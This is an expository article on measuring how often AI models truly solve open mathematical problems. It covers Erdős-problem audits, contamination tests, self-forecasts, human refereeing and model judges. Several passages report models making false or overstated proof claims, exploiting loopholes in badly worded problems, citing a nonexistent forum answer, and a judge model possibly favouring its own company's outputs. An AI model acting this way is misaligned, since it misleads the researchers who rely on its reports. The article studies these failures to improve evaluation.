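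Even in the first round, the random sample produced a higher share of claims than the 20 hand-picked conjectures had. The most likely reason is that the models had improved between the two trials, although the instructions also differed. A change of model can hide the effect of how problems are chosen, so the two trials can't show how much either one mattered. No experts checked the 125 claims, and Jenne and colleagues warn readers not to treat them as newly solved problems. Their sample represents recent conjectures much better than the Epoch AI benchmarks do, but it has no verified success rate.

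The random sample included conjectures with low tractability scores as well as high ones, so it could be used to test the scores. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures the models claimed to have proved and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. The 20 conjectures with the highest scores are therefore probably easier than average, but they are unlikely to be the 20 easiest.

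### A model that picked its own problems

A weak model, GPT-5 Mini, scored thousands of conjectures for a stronger one to attempt. A strong model might be better at judging which problems it can solve itself. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They chose this field because their team includes specialists who could assess the answers.

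On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be relatively unknown and half somewhat known among specialists, so that the model wouldn't choose only obscure and easy questions. The 50% requirement excluded the most famous problems in the field. The model also forecast its chance of success on each problem, with values between 50% and 99%.

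The model worked on all 100 problems until 1 September. It could search the web and arXiv, run calculations and save files. Several copies worked in parallel as researchers and reviewers, and a claimed solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. The team also has a Lean proof for every solution, although some of these proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover.

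The team then audited the list and removed 13 problems:

| What happened to the problem | Number | In the final count? |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in published work before the forecasts | 6 | No |
| Solved by the model while it was making the list | 2 | No |
| Unclear or badly stated | 5 | No |
| Solved by the model after the forecasts | 9 | Yes, as successes |
| Solved by others after the forecasts | 3 | Yes, as failures |
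| Still open after the attempt | 75 | Yes, as failures |

Eight problems had been solved before the model gave its forecasts. The list marked three of them as solved but described the other five as open. The team had asked for open problems, but the model failed to find the existing solutions to those five.

The model had solved two of the eight while preparing the list. One was a conjecture that a certain weighted surface area is always below 2 for a convex body, in any number of dimensions. The model disproved it by finding a nine-dimensional cube, with sides of length 4.8, whose weighted surface area exceeds 2. A person can check this result by hand, but it can't count as a successful forecast because the model gave its 99% chance of success after it already had the answer.

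Five more problems had no clear true-or-false question that matched the source. The model had "solved" two of these only because the list's wording left out conditions. One was a conjecture about an equation in which a certain quantity is raised to a power a. It stated that, outside a small range of values for a, every solution of a certain kind must be quadratic, meaning that no variable appears with a power above two. The wording allowed a = 0. Any positive quantity raised to the power 0 is 1, so the equation then holds for every function of that kind, including ones with a fourth power. The model's answer was correct for the question as written, but it didn't address the problem the mathematicians had in mind. In the other case, the wording left out a requirement that certain weights be whole numbers, and the model's counterexample used fractions.

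The team noticed these two gaps because the model exploited them. A similar gap in one of the 75 unanswered problems would be harder to spot, so the final 87 may still include a few badly stated ones.

The audit reduced the model's successes from 13 in 100 problems to 9 in 87, or 10.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 18.5%). The success rate fell by less than three percentage points, but 4 of the 13 apparent successes, almost a third, didn't count. A team that counted successes without checking when each problem was solved and what its authors meant would have claimed far too many.

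### Poor probabilities, useful ranking

The model's average forecast was 61.7%. If its forecasts had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. It was too confident at every level:

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

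Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from a simpler statement, which still has to be proved. For example, the model forecast a 90% chance of solving a problem about the shape of a particular surface, but only reduced it to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. It forecast an 85% chance on another problem, but showed only that the answer depends on the signs of two numbers, without determining those signs.

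The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time, which requires no information about the problems. Forecasting the overall success rate of 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093, but that requires knowing the rate in advance.

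Forecasts can be far too high and still rank problems usefully. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only the ranking. Pairing each of the 9 problems the model solved with each of the 78 it didn't gives 702 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the solved problem had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. Random forecasts would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The model's forecasts scored 0.714, or about 501 of the 702 pairs.

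The model's average forecast was 70% for the problems it solved and 61% for the others. Most of the bad Brier score comes from the forecasts being too high overall. Lowering every forecast by 51 points (which would push a few slightly below zero) would cut the score from 0.351 to about 0.087. Forecasting 10.3% every time would score 0.093, which is only slightly worse, so the model's ranking of the problems contains some information but not a lot. The correction is possible only in hindsight, because nobody knew the overall success rate when the model made its forecasts.

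The ranking could still help someone decide where to start. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had given a chance of 75% or more (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician who attempted only those 17 would have found almost half of the solutions with a fifth of the attempts. This filtering would also have raised the reported success rate from 10% to 24%, for the same model and the same list.

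With only nine successes, some of this could be luck. If the forecasts contained no information, 17 problems chosen at random would include at least 4 of the solved ones about 7% of the time. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems with forecasts of 70% or more, and 3 of the 61 with lower forecasts.

### Related problems and unequal effort

The nine solutions rest on about six independent ideas, because one argument settled two linked problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces and another settled three linked problems about surfaces. To account for these links, Khaitan and colleagues sorted the problems into 66 groups and calculated how much AUROC would vary if the groups were drawn again at random. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.91. It includes 0.5, the score for random guessing, so the study suggests that the model can rank problems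 by difficulty but doesn't establish it.

The mix of problems also affected the success rate. Before the five badly stated questions were removed, the list had 46 lesser-known problems and 46 better-known ones that were still open. The model solved 8 of the lesser-known problems (17%) and 1 of the better-known ones (2%). If the team had asked for 90% lesser-known problems, the weighted average success rate would have been about 16%, and with 10% it would have been about 4%. The ranking's AUROC was also 0.73 among the lesser-known problems alone, so it did more than separate them from the better-known ones.

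The model kept only problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so nobody knows whether it would have solved some of those it rejected. The result also comes from one model in one field. The model could search the web throughout, and the study doesn't describe a uniform literature search for each of the nine solutions, so it can't rule out that the model rediscovered an obscure published result.

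The study had no fixed budget, and Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many attempts or tokens went into each problem. It is also unclear what the forecasts meant, because the team describes them as chances of success in one or two focused sessions, while the original list assumed an investigation of several weeks. If the model worked longer on the problems it had rated highly, it would probably have solved more of them for that reason alone, making its ranking look more accurate than it was. Giving every problem the same budget would rule this out.

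## Whether a listed problem is open and correctly stated

A model can give a correct answer and still not solve an open problem. Someone may have published the solution years ago. The list may state a different question from the one its author meant to ask, or its wording may allow an unintended trivial answer. Removing problems with such mistakes cut one list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis to 87, and Malinowski's model made a similar mistake when it misread two physics questions.

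These mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 problems on a list already have published solutions, and a model with web access finds all 20 solutions. If it also solves 1% of the other 980 problems, it will return about 10 new solutions. Two thirds of its apparent successes will be old results, even though 98% of the problems on the list were open.

### Ten lost solutions announced as new

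In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the web page for Erdős Problem 339, which was marked open. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might contain an answer. The model found a published solution on the first try. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then asked GPT-5 about every problem listed as open on Bloom's site. Their prompt told the model to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that the model found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others.

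In October Sellke announced the finds and described the problems as "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Bloom, who warns on his site that "open" reflects only his current belief, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

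Sawhney and Sellke write that, in practice, the label "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. The label therefore described the result of a search, which may have been short for an obscure problem.

Some of the answers that GPT-5 found online were very hard to recognise, although Olson (2025) wrote in the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. Erdős Problem 515 is whether a certain integral stays finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper settles it with a more general theorem, but uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5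 translated and explained.

Finding such papers saves people from working on questions that someone has already answered. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. Unsuccessful searches are useful too. Bloom, Tao and others began posting them on the problem pages, and Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

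### What happened to 700 answers

From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the count at each stage, including the failures:

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
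| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| New solutions, two of them partial | 4 | 0.6% |

The biggest surprise is the drop from 63 to 13. The other 50 answers were mathematically valid, but they solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team hadn't passed them on to Aletheia, so it had to guess what some technical terms meant. "Convolution", for example, is a way of combining two functions f and g. Its value at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n in one standard convention, and over all pairs with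 ab = n in another. A proof about one may not apply to the other.

For five of the 13 remaining answers, Aletheia found the solution in the literature and cited it. For four more, it worked out a solution that people later found in older work. One of these four, Problem 397, which Aletheia resolved with a counterexample, is almost identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Another, Problem 1089, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know that they had settled a question of Erdős's.

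That leaves four new solutions. The team once counted nine, and still counted five in the first version of its paper, in January 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) reported four in a summary that February. The count fell because of older solutions that turned up and closer study of what the problems meant, and rarely because of errors in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues report that this last stage of checking took longer than any other part of the work.

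They also judged that none of the five solutions they first counted as new would make a research paper by itself. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. They thought more highly of the solution to Problem 1051, which Aletheia and several mathematicians later built into a paper about irrational sums of rapidly converging series.

### Why 13 of 700 is not a rate of proof

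Nine of Aletheia's 13 meaningful successes were answers that already existed in print, and for five of those it only had to find and cite them. Excluding the nine lowers the success rate from 1.9% to 0.6%, and also excluding partial solutions lowers it to 0.3% (2 in 700). Only nine of the 700 entries (1.3%) turned out to have an earlier solution, but they make up 69% of the meaningful successes.

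The count may also miss some correct answers. No person read the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected. Most of the mathematicians who graded the rest in the first round weren't specialists in the relevant fields, and the team accepted noisier judgements to grade faster.

Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were open and correctly stated, because the team closely checked a problem's wording and history only when Aletheia's answer looked correct. The failures may include more problems that had overlooked solutions or were worded too poorly to answer.

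The study gives solid evidence that in one week a single agent produced four results that nobody has yet traced to an earlier source. The agent also produced 137 clearly wrong answers and 50 correct answers to unintended questions. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty because someone may still find older solutions.

### When the statement itself is wrong

Some problems are unclear or misstated before anyone gives them to a model. Erdős often stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to decide which version was most sensible, according to Quanta Magazine. In Problem 75, the site faithfully copied a mistake from a 1995 paper by Erdős. The problem asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists that needs uncountably many colours if no two connected points may share a colour. The correct version requires both the number of points and the number of colours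 to be the smallest uncountable infinity, but Erdős left out the condition on points.

Aletheia applied a theorem from 2020 to correctly solve the version on the site, which lacked a condition. The team learned of the omission only when it consulted outside experts. Erdős had stated the question correctly in two other papers, so comparing all three papers would have revealed the missing condition.

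Sometimes a problem has several reasonable readings with different answers. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems stated in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. One of the doubtful cases, Problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The density of a set is the share of whole numbers that belong to it. If that share keeps fluctuating as you count higher, mathematicians can use its highest or lowest long-run value, called the upper or lower density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open, although the site now marks the problem as solved.

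Bloom, who helps keep the list, wrote in a February 2026 discussion in the Lean community's chat that for many problems it is "somewhat of a matter of taste" when they count as solved. His example was a proof that covers all sufficiently large numbers but leaves a finite, perhaps enormous, calculation for the rest.

### Solving recent problems with and without the web

Even when the list is accurate, a model can have an unfair advantage from contamination, which means that the solution, or most of it, was already in the model's training data or in pages it could read. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of contamination in October 2026, using 40 problems that had been open until 2026 and now had checked solutions, most with public Lean proofs.

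Seven agents tried each problem under three conditions. In the first, closed-book condition, they had no access to literature. In the second, they could search a frozen library of papers, encyclopaedia articles and forum posts from before 6 January 2026, when the solutions weren't yet available. In the third, they could use the live web. Each attempt lasted up to three hours, and only a Lean proof accepted by two separate checkers counted.

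Several agents gave up within minutes, so the team ran everything a second time with a harness that told them to continue. These are the results of the second run:

| Agent | Closed-book | Frozen library | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
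| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The frozen library makes the experiment convincing because it let agents look up background theorems but didn't improve their results. The live web helped by giving them access to the solutions. Across both runs, the agents solved 181 problems with web access, and in 167 of those cases the agent had opened a page, paper or repository containing the published solution. For Erdős Problem 152, all 28 attempts without the live web failed. With the live web, 11 of 14 succeeded, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a Lean proof.

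Most of the other successes came from three unusually easy problems, which people had first solved with short constructions. Without access to the live web, the agents succeeded 53 times over both runs, and 44 of those successes were on these three problems.

### Training cutoffs

In a closed-book test, a model can still reproduce a solution from its training data. The usual safeguard is the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain nothing new. A model with a cutoff of 30 June can't have been trained on a solution that first appeared the following September.

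Yao and colleagues argue that comparing solution dates with a model's cutoff isn't enough, because AI systems now produce many of the solutions. According to the solution materials, an AI system produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 recently solved problems in their full collection, and in 46 cases an OpenAI model was involved. A later model from the same company may have inherited what the earlier one learned. For each agent they therefore also report a score that excludes problems solved before its cutoff and problems solved by its own company's models.

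This filter leaves 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1-sol, and the model's closed-book score changes from 7 of 40 (18%) to 4 of 15 (27%). The filter also changed the mix of problems, since it kept all three easy ones and most of the 25 it removed were ones that OpenAI's systems had solved. With 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 55%. For both reasons, the higher rate doesn't show that contamination had lowered the score. The filter leaves only five problems for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the model came out in September and Yao and colleagues treated its release date as its cutoff.

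Problems that are still open avoid this difficulty, and the test included ten of them. No agent solved any of them without access to the live web. In three of the live-web runs, both checkers accepted a proof of one supposedly open problem, but Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution. An "open" label can go out of date during a study. The team reviewed an earlier version of its collection and found that four problems listed as open had been solved during 2026. One was whether the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + … is irrational.

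Adamczewski and Bloom propose that once somebody solves a problem in a benchmark of open problems, evaluators should drop it for every model with a later training cutoff and compare all models on the problems that remain. This keeps the comparison fair, but the set shrinks over time and the hardest problems stay in it longest.

### When a proof recombines known methods

A model can also reproduce an existing proof without any sign that it is doing so. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years how many parity checks a certain error-correcting code needs. The code is built from a network of n points, and an easy argument shows that about n checks are enough. GPT-5's first responses were that fewer would not be enough, and one cited a forum answer that did not exist. When they challenged this,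 GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least about n/2 checks.

The two researchers then found a construction that achieves this number, which seemed to complete the answer. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 gave. A new query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. GPT-5 may have reproduced a proof from its training data, a danger that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's logs for copying, but such a search can't detect what a model absorbed during training.

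At one extreme, a model copies a whole proof. At the other, which Tao describes in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, it applies or combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Many AI solutions fall in between.

In the search for lost solutions, GPT-5 reached a partial result on Problem 750 by adding a very small step to a theorem it found. A search engine would not have supplied the step, though few mathematicians would call it a discovery. The theorem is that, in certain cases, any m points of a large graph include at least (1 − ε)m that split into two groups with no connections inside either group. The problem requires a single group of almost m/2 points with no connections between them. GPT-5 deduced that the larger of the two groups must have at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is enough.

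Those who see such work as ordinary research can point to Adamczewski and Bloom, who write that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by changing a known method in a small way that everyone had missed. Disqualifying proofs because they use known methods would rule out a great deal of published mathematics. Combining known ideas can also be informative. Nature quotes Tao on an AI solution that implicitly connected numbers with probability, although the model worked entirely in the problem's original terms.

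Some solutions are close to their sources, which supports calling it retrieval. Barreto, who helped obtain AI solutions to Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Three of them appear to draw on work by Pomerance, and the fourth resembles an informal argument that a user posted in the problem's discussion thread. Feng and colleagues think it very plausible that people had already found most of the apparently new solutions but never published them because they seemed too minor.

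I would not stretch either argument to cover every result.

The retrieval argument explains many of the early Erdős results well, but not GPT-6 Astra's work on Problem 74. Nobody knew of a proof when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their tests, and the answer was the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors had suspected. The model disproved the conjecture in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments on a first inspection. A model reproducing one hidden source would be unlikely to give such different arguments.

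A correct proof solves an open problem if no published work contains the complete answer, even if the proof uses familiar methods. A success rate can be based on this test alone. Judging whether the proof also contains a new idea is a separate task, which takes specialists time.

### Checks before counting a success

The easiest checks are the ones made before the model first attempts the problem. Someone should read the problem in its original source, compare it with the author's other statements of it, and give the model the definitions along with the question. If the person who posed the problem is alive, asking them by email may settle what they meant.

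A separate literature search should come next. The prompt should include the problem's full statement, because an entry number from a recent list won't appear in older papers, and a warning that the "open" label may be wrong. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and easy to verify, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. A search that finds nothing makes an earlier solution less likely but doesn't rule one out.

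It also helps to check a problem's statement for flaws before trying to solve it. Yao and colleagues had one AI reviewer compare each Lean statement with its source and another look for loopholes that would make it easy to prove or refute. They also ran Lean's automatic proof tools on all 200 statements in their collection, and the tools solved none of them. When an agent solves a problem listed as open, their rule is to suspect the statement first and review it before claiming anything.

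A correct proof must also match the scope of the question. Yao and colleagues don't accept a proof as a full solution if it covers only a special case, adds an assumption or holds only for "sufficiently large n". A second literature search should use the main steps of the proof, since an older paper may contain the same argument under another name. Guruswami and Gopalan's experience suggests that a fresh chat is best for this search. If the model had web access, its log lists the pages it opened. If it didn't, the date of any known solution can be compared with the model's training cutoff.

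Evaluators should record each result as a new solution, a partial one, a rediscovery, a citation or an answer to a misstated question. Only new solutions belong in the numerator of a strict success rate. Correcting the denominator usually matters less. If Feng and colleagues removed all 59 problems with an unintended reading or an earlier solution, their rate of new solutions would rise only from 4 in 700 (0.57%) to 4 in 641 (0.62%).

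Finally, it helps to show the result to specialists before announcing it. Feng and colleagues' count of new solutions fell further after they circulated the answers privately among outside experts, and Barreto's announcement about Problem 333 lasted only a few hours on a public forum.

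## How claimed solutions are checked

A claimed solution to a genuinely open problem can be wrong. When a model solves few of the problems it attempts, even a good checker accepts enough wrong answers to distort the success rate.

Suppose a model attempts 100 open problems and solves 5. It presents a false proof for 30% of the other 95 and admits failure on the rest. It therefore makes 5 correct claims and, on average, 28.5 false ones, so 15% of its claims are correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct claim and 10% of the false ones. It will accept the 5 correct claims and about 2.85 false ones, so 36% of the accepted claims will be false. The measured success rate will be 7.9% instead of 5%.

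The general formula has four inputs. Let s be the share of problems the model solves, and f the share of the remaining problems on which it makes a false claim. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − s) × f × b ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × f × b]

The table keeps the same checker and the same rate of false claims, and changes only how many problems the model solves.

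| Solved, of 100 | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 36% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 11% | 22.4% |
| 40 | 1.8 | 4% | 41.8% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. If the model solves 5 problems in 100, the checker must accept fewer than 1% of the wrong answers to keep them below 5% of all accepted answers.

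The formula contains f and b only as a product, so a model's honesty matters as much as the checker's skill. If a model offers a solution to 90 of the 100 problems, as Lauren Williams's estimate suggests, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises from 36% to 63%. The share was slightly higher for Google DeepMind's Aletheia on the Erdős problems, where 69% of its clearly graded answers were wrong even after its own checker had filtered them.

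### Expert referees

A referee reads a written proof and returns a judgement, usually with a list of errors. The most careful trials of this method on AI proofs come from First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians. Its contributors have already solved the problems, so they aren't open, but the solutions have never been public. A system therefore can't look up the answers, and the organisers know that each problem has a short proof.

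In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them and released the solutions about a week later. They did not grade any attempts themselves, although *First Proof* (2026), which set out the experiment, had acknowledged that assessing the answers needs a human expert. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, and its researchers at first thought their model's proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, OpenAI withdrew that judgement in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), after the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of the other proofs were likely to be correct.

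For some problems, people at OpenAI also chose the best of several attempts. They can misjudge a proof when making that choice, as happened with problem 2, so the same kind of mistake could affect which attempts are shown for other problems.

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited thirty referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. One of these was ProofCouncil, whose developers include Liam Price, the amateur who had helped to solve Erdős problems. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault, leaving 39 submissions.

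Two or three specialists read each submission without knowing which system had written it. They could grade a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass. The organisers told them to treat a gap as minor if they were so sure a competent mathematician could repair it that they wouldn't need to see the repair.

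Across the four systems combined, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. For individual systems, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven" passes for ProofCouncil and four or five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. These counts are ranges because some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions. With ten problems, one borderline verdict changes a system's success rate by ten percentage points.

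Problem 3 shows how much judgement a pass can involve. It concerns several coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem was to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The condition fails at p = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%, less than the required 40%.

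The mathematicians who contributed the problem could prove that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and it may hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that it holds for two families of fractions, one of them apparently new. ProofCouncil missed the connection to an older conjecture that gives the contributors their range. All three referees asked for minor revisions, so the answer passed. The mathematics was correct, but nobody has settled the question for every p.

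The referees also had to decide which parts of each proof to be suspicious of. The systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Another answer to Problem 3, from the University of California, Los Angeles, cited the literature for two key lemmas (intermediate results). Neither seemed to be in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas.

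Even specialists often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses these submissions to test automatic graders. The test excludes one error-prone system and includes only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, which implies that the referees disagreed on 13 or 14 others, almost half of the total without that system. Some of these disagreements may be mild. On Problem 1, for instance, one referee called ProofCouncil's answer essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, mainly to the wording.

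Refereeing is also slow. The referees met at Harvard for two days to write at least 78 reports, two for each of the 39 submissions. Checking the 125 unchecked claims in the study by Jenne and colleagues the same way would take at least 250 reports from specialists in many fields. Williams calls grading AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task".

In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof tried to reduce the number of bad proofs that referees had to read. Wrong answers could now receive negative scores, so a system did better to submit nothing than to submit a bad proof (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a missing answer scored zero, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If right answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, a system would gain on average from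 answering only when its chance of being right was above 50%.

ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems, GPT-6 Astra 7, a university harness called MerLean 4 and Anthropic's Siege 3. Humanize, which runs on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege was the only system that declined to answer any problems, and it declined five. It made false claims on two of the seven problems it failed to solve, while Astra made them on all three of its failures. Siege solved only 30% of the problems, but 60% of the answers it submitted were right. Astra scored 70% on both measures.

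*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that the third round's 0.5 threshold allows minor errors that are easy to correct. It also warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised the limit on human proofs from eight pages to twelve, and its referees began scoring correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Separate scores make a pass easier to interpret. Of GPT-6 Astra's 10 answers, 7 were correct, but only 4 of the 10 cited earlier work adequately.

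### Language models as judges

Models can read a proof in minutes, which makes them attractive as referees. Li and colleagues used them to judge answers to all 82 problems in OpenProblemBench. Seven models each submitted one answer per problem, and four models judged every answer, producing 2,296 reviews. Each judge received the exact problem statement and the finished answer. It listed what a solution had to establish, checked the main steps and could repeat calculations, but it wasn't allowed to fill in missing steps. It then labeled the answer solved, partial or unsolved, with reasons.

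The judges disagreed about how many problems each model had solved:

| Model that wrote the answers | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi-K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
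| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first under every judge, so its position is fairly certain. Its success rate is less certain, ranging from 11% to 18% depending on the judge. Comparisons between models vary even more. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 times as many problems as GLM-5.3 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, but only 1.5 times as many when GLM-5.3 itself was the judge.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts (73%) to the two OpenAI models, one of which was itself. The other three judges gave those two models 47 of their 119 (39%). GPT-5.6 Sol may favour proofs written in a style like its own, or it may detect gaps in the non-OpenAI models' proofs that the other judges miss. The counts fit both explanations, and only experts who read the disputed proofs could decide between them.

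If an answer counted as a success only when all four judges accepted it, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would fall to 10%, or eight answers. Seven of the eight are in physics and one is in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of gap between the fields partly to their choice of problems, because the mathematics questions include many famous conjectures, while many of the physics questions ask for an extension of a known construction.

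One of the eight concerns networks in which every point has the same even number of connections. In 1935 Linus Pauling estimated the number of ways to put an arrow on every connection so that equal numbers of arrows enter and leave each point. The open question was whether the error per point in that estimate vanishes as the number of connections at each point grows, however large the network is. GPT-6 Astra's answer bounds the error regardless of the network's size. Qwen3.8-Max proved the result only for networks that aren't too large compared with the number of connections at each point, so its answer didn't count as solved. A careless judge could miss that restriction because the two proofs have similar-sounding conclusions.

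Agreement among all four judges would be very strong evidence if their mistakes were unrelated. If each judge independently accepted 10% of wrong answers, all four would accept the same wrong answer only once in 10,000 cases. But if they all miss the same subtle gaps, they could all accept up to 10% of wrong answers, and the three extra judges would add nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the judges' agreement how often the judges are wrong.

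A solution and the program used to check it can share a mistake. For a problem about counting certain patterns on surfaces, Kimi-K3 wrote a program and tested it against a second, brute-force program. The test couldn't reveal the error because both programs used the same incorrect convention. The error was found using an independent identity.

The judges differed even more about overclaiming, which means stating a stronger result than the argument supports. A typical case is a proof that needs an unproved assumption but presents its conclusion as certain. Kimi-K3 found overclaims in 13 of GLM-5.3's 82 answers, whereas GLM-5.3 found them in 59 of its own. Estimates of f, the rate at which a model makes false claims, would therefore vary widely depending on which judge's reviews were used.

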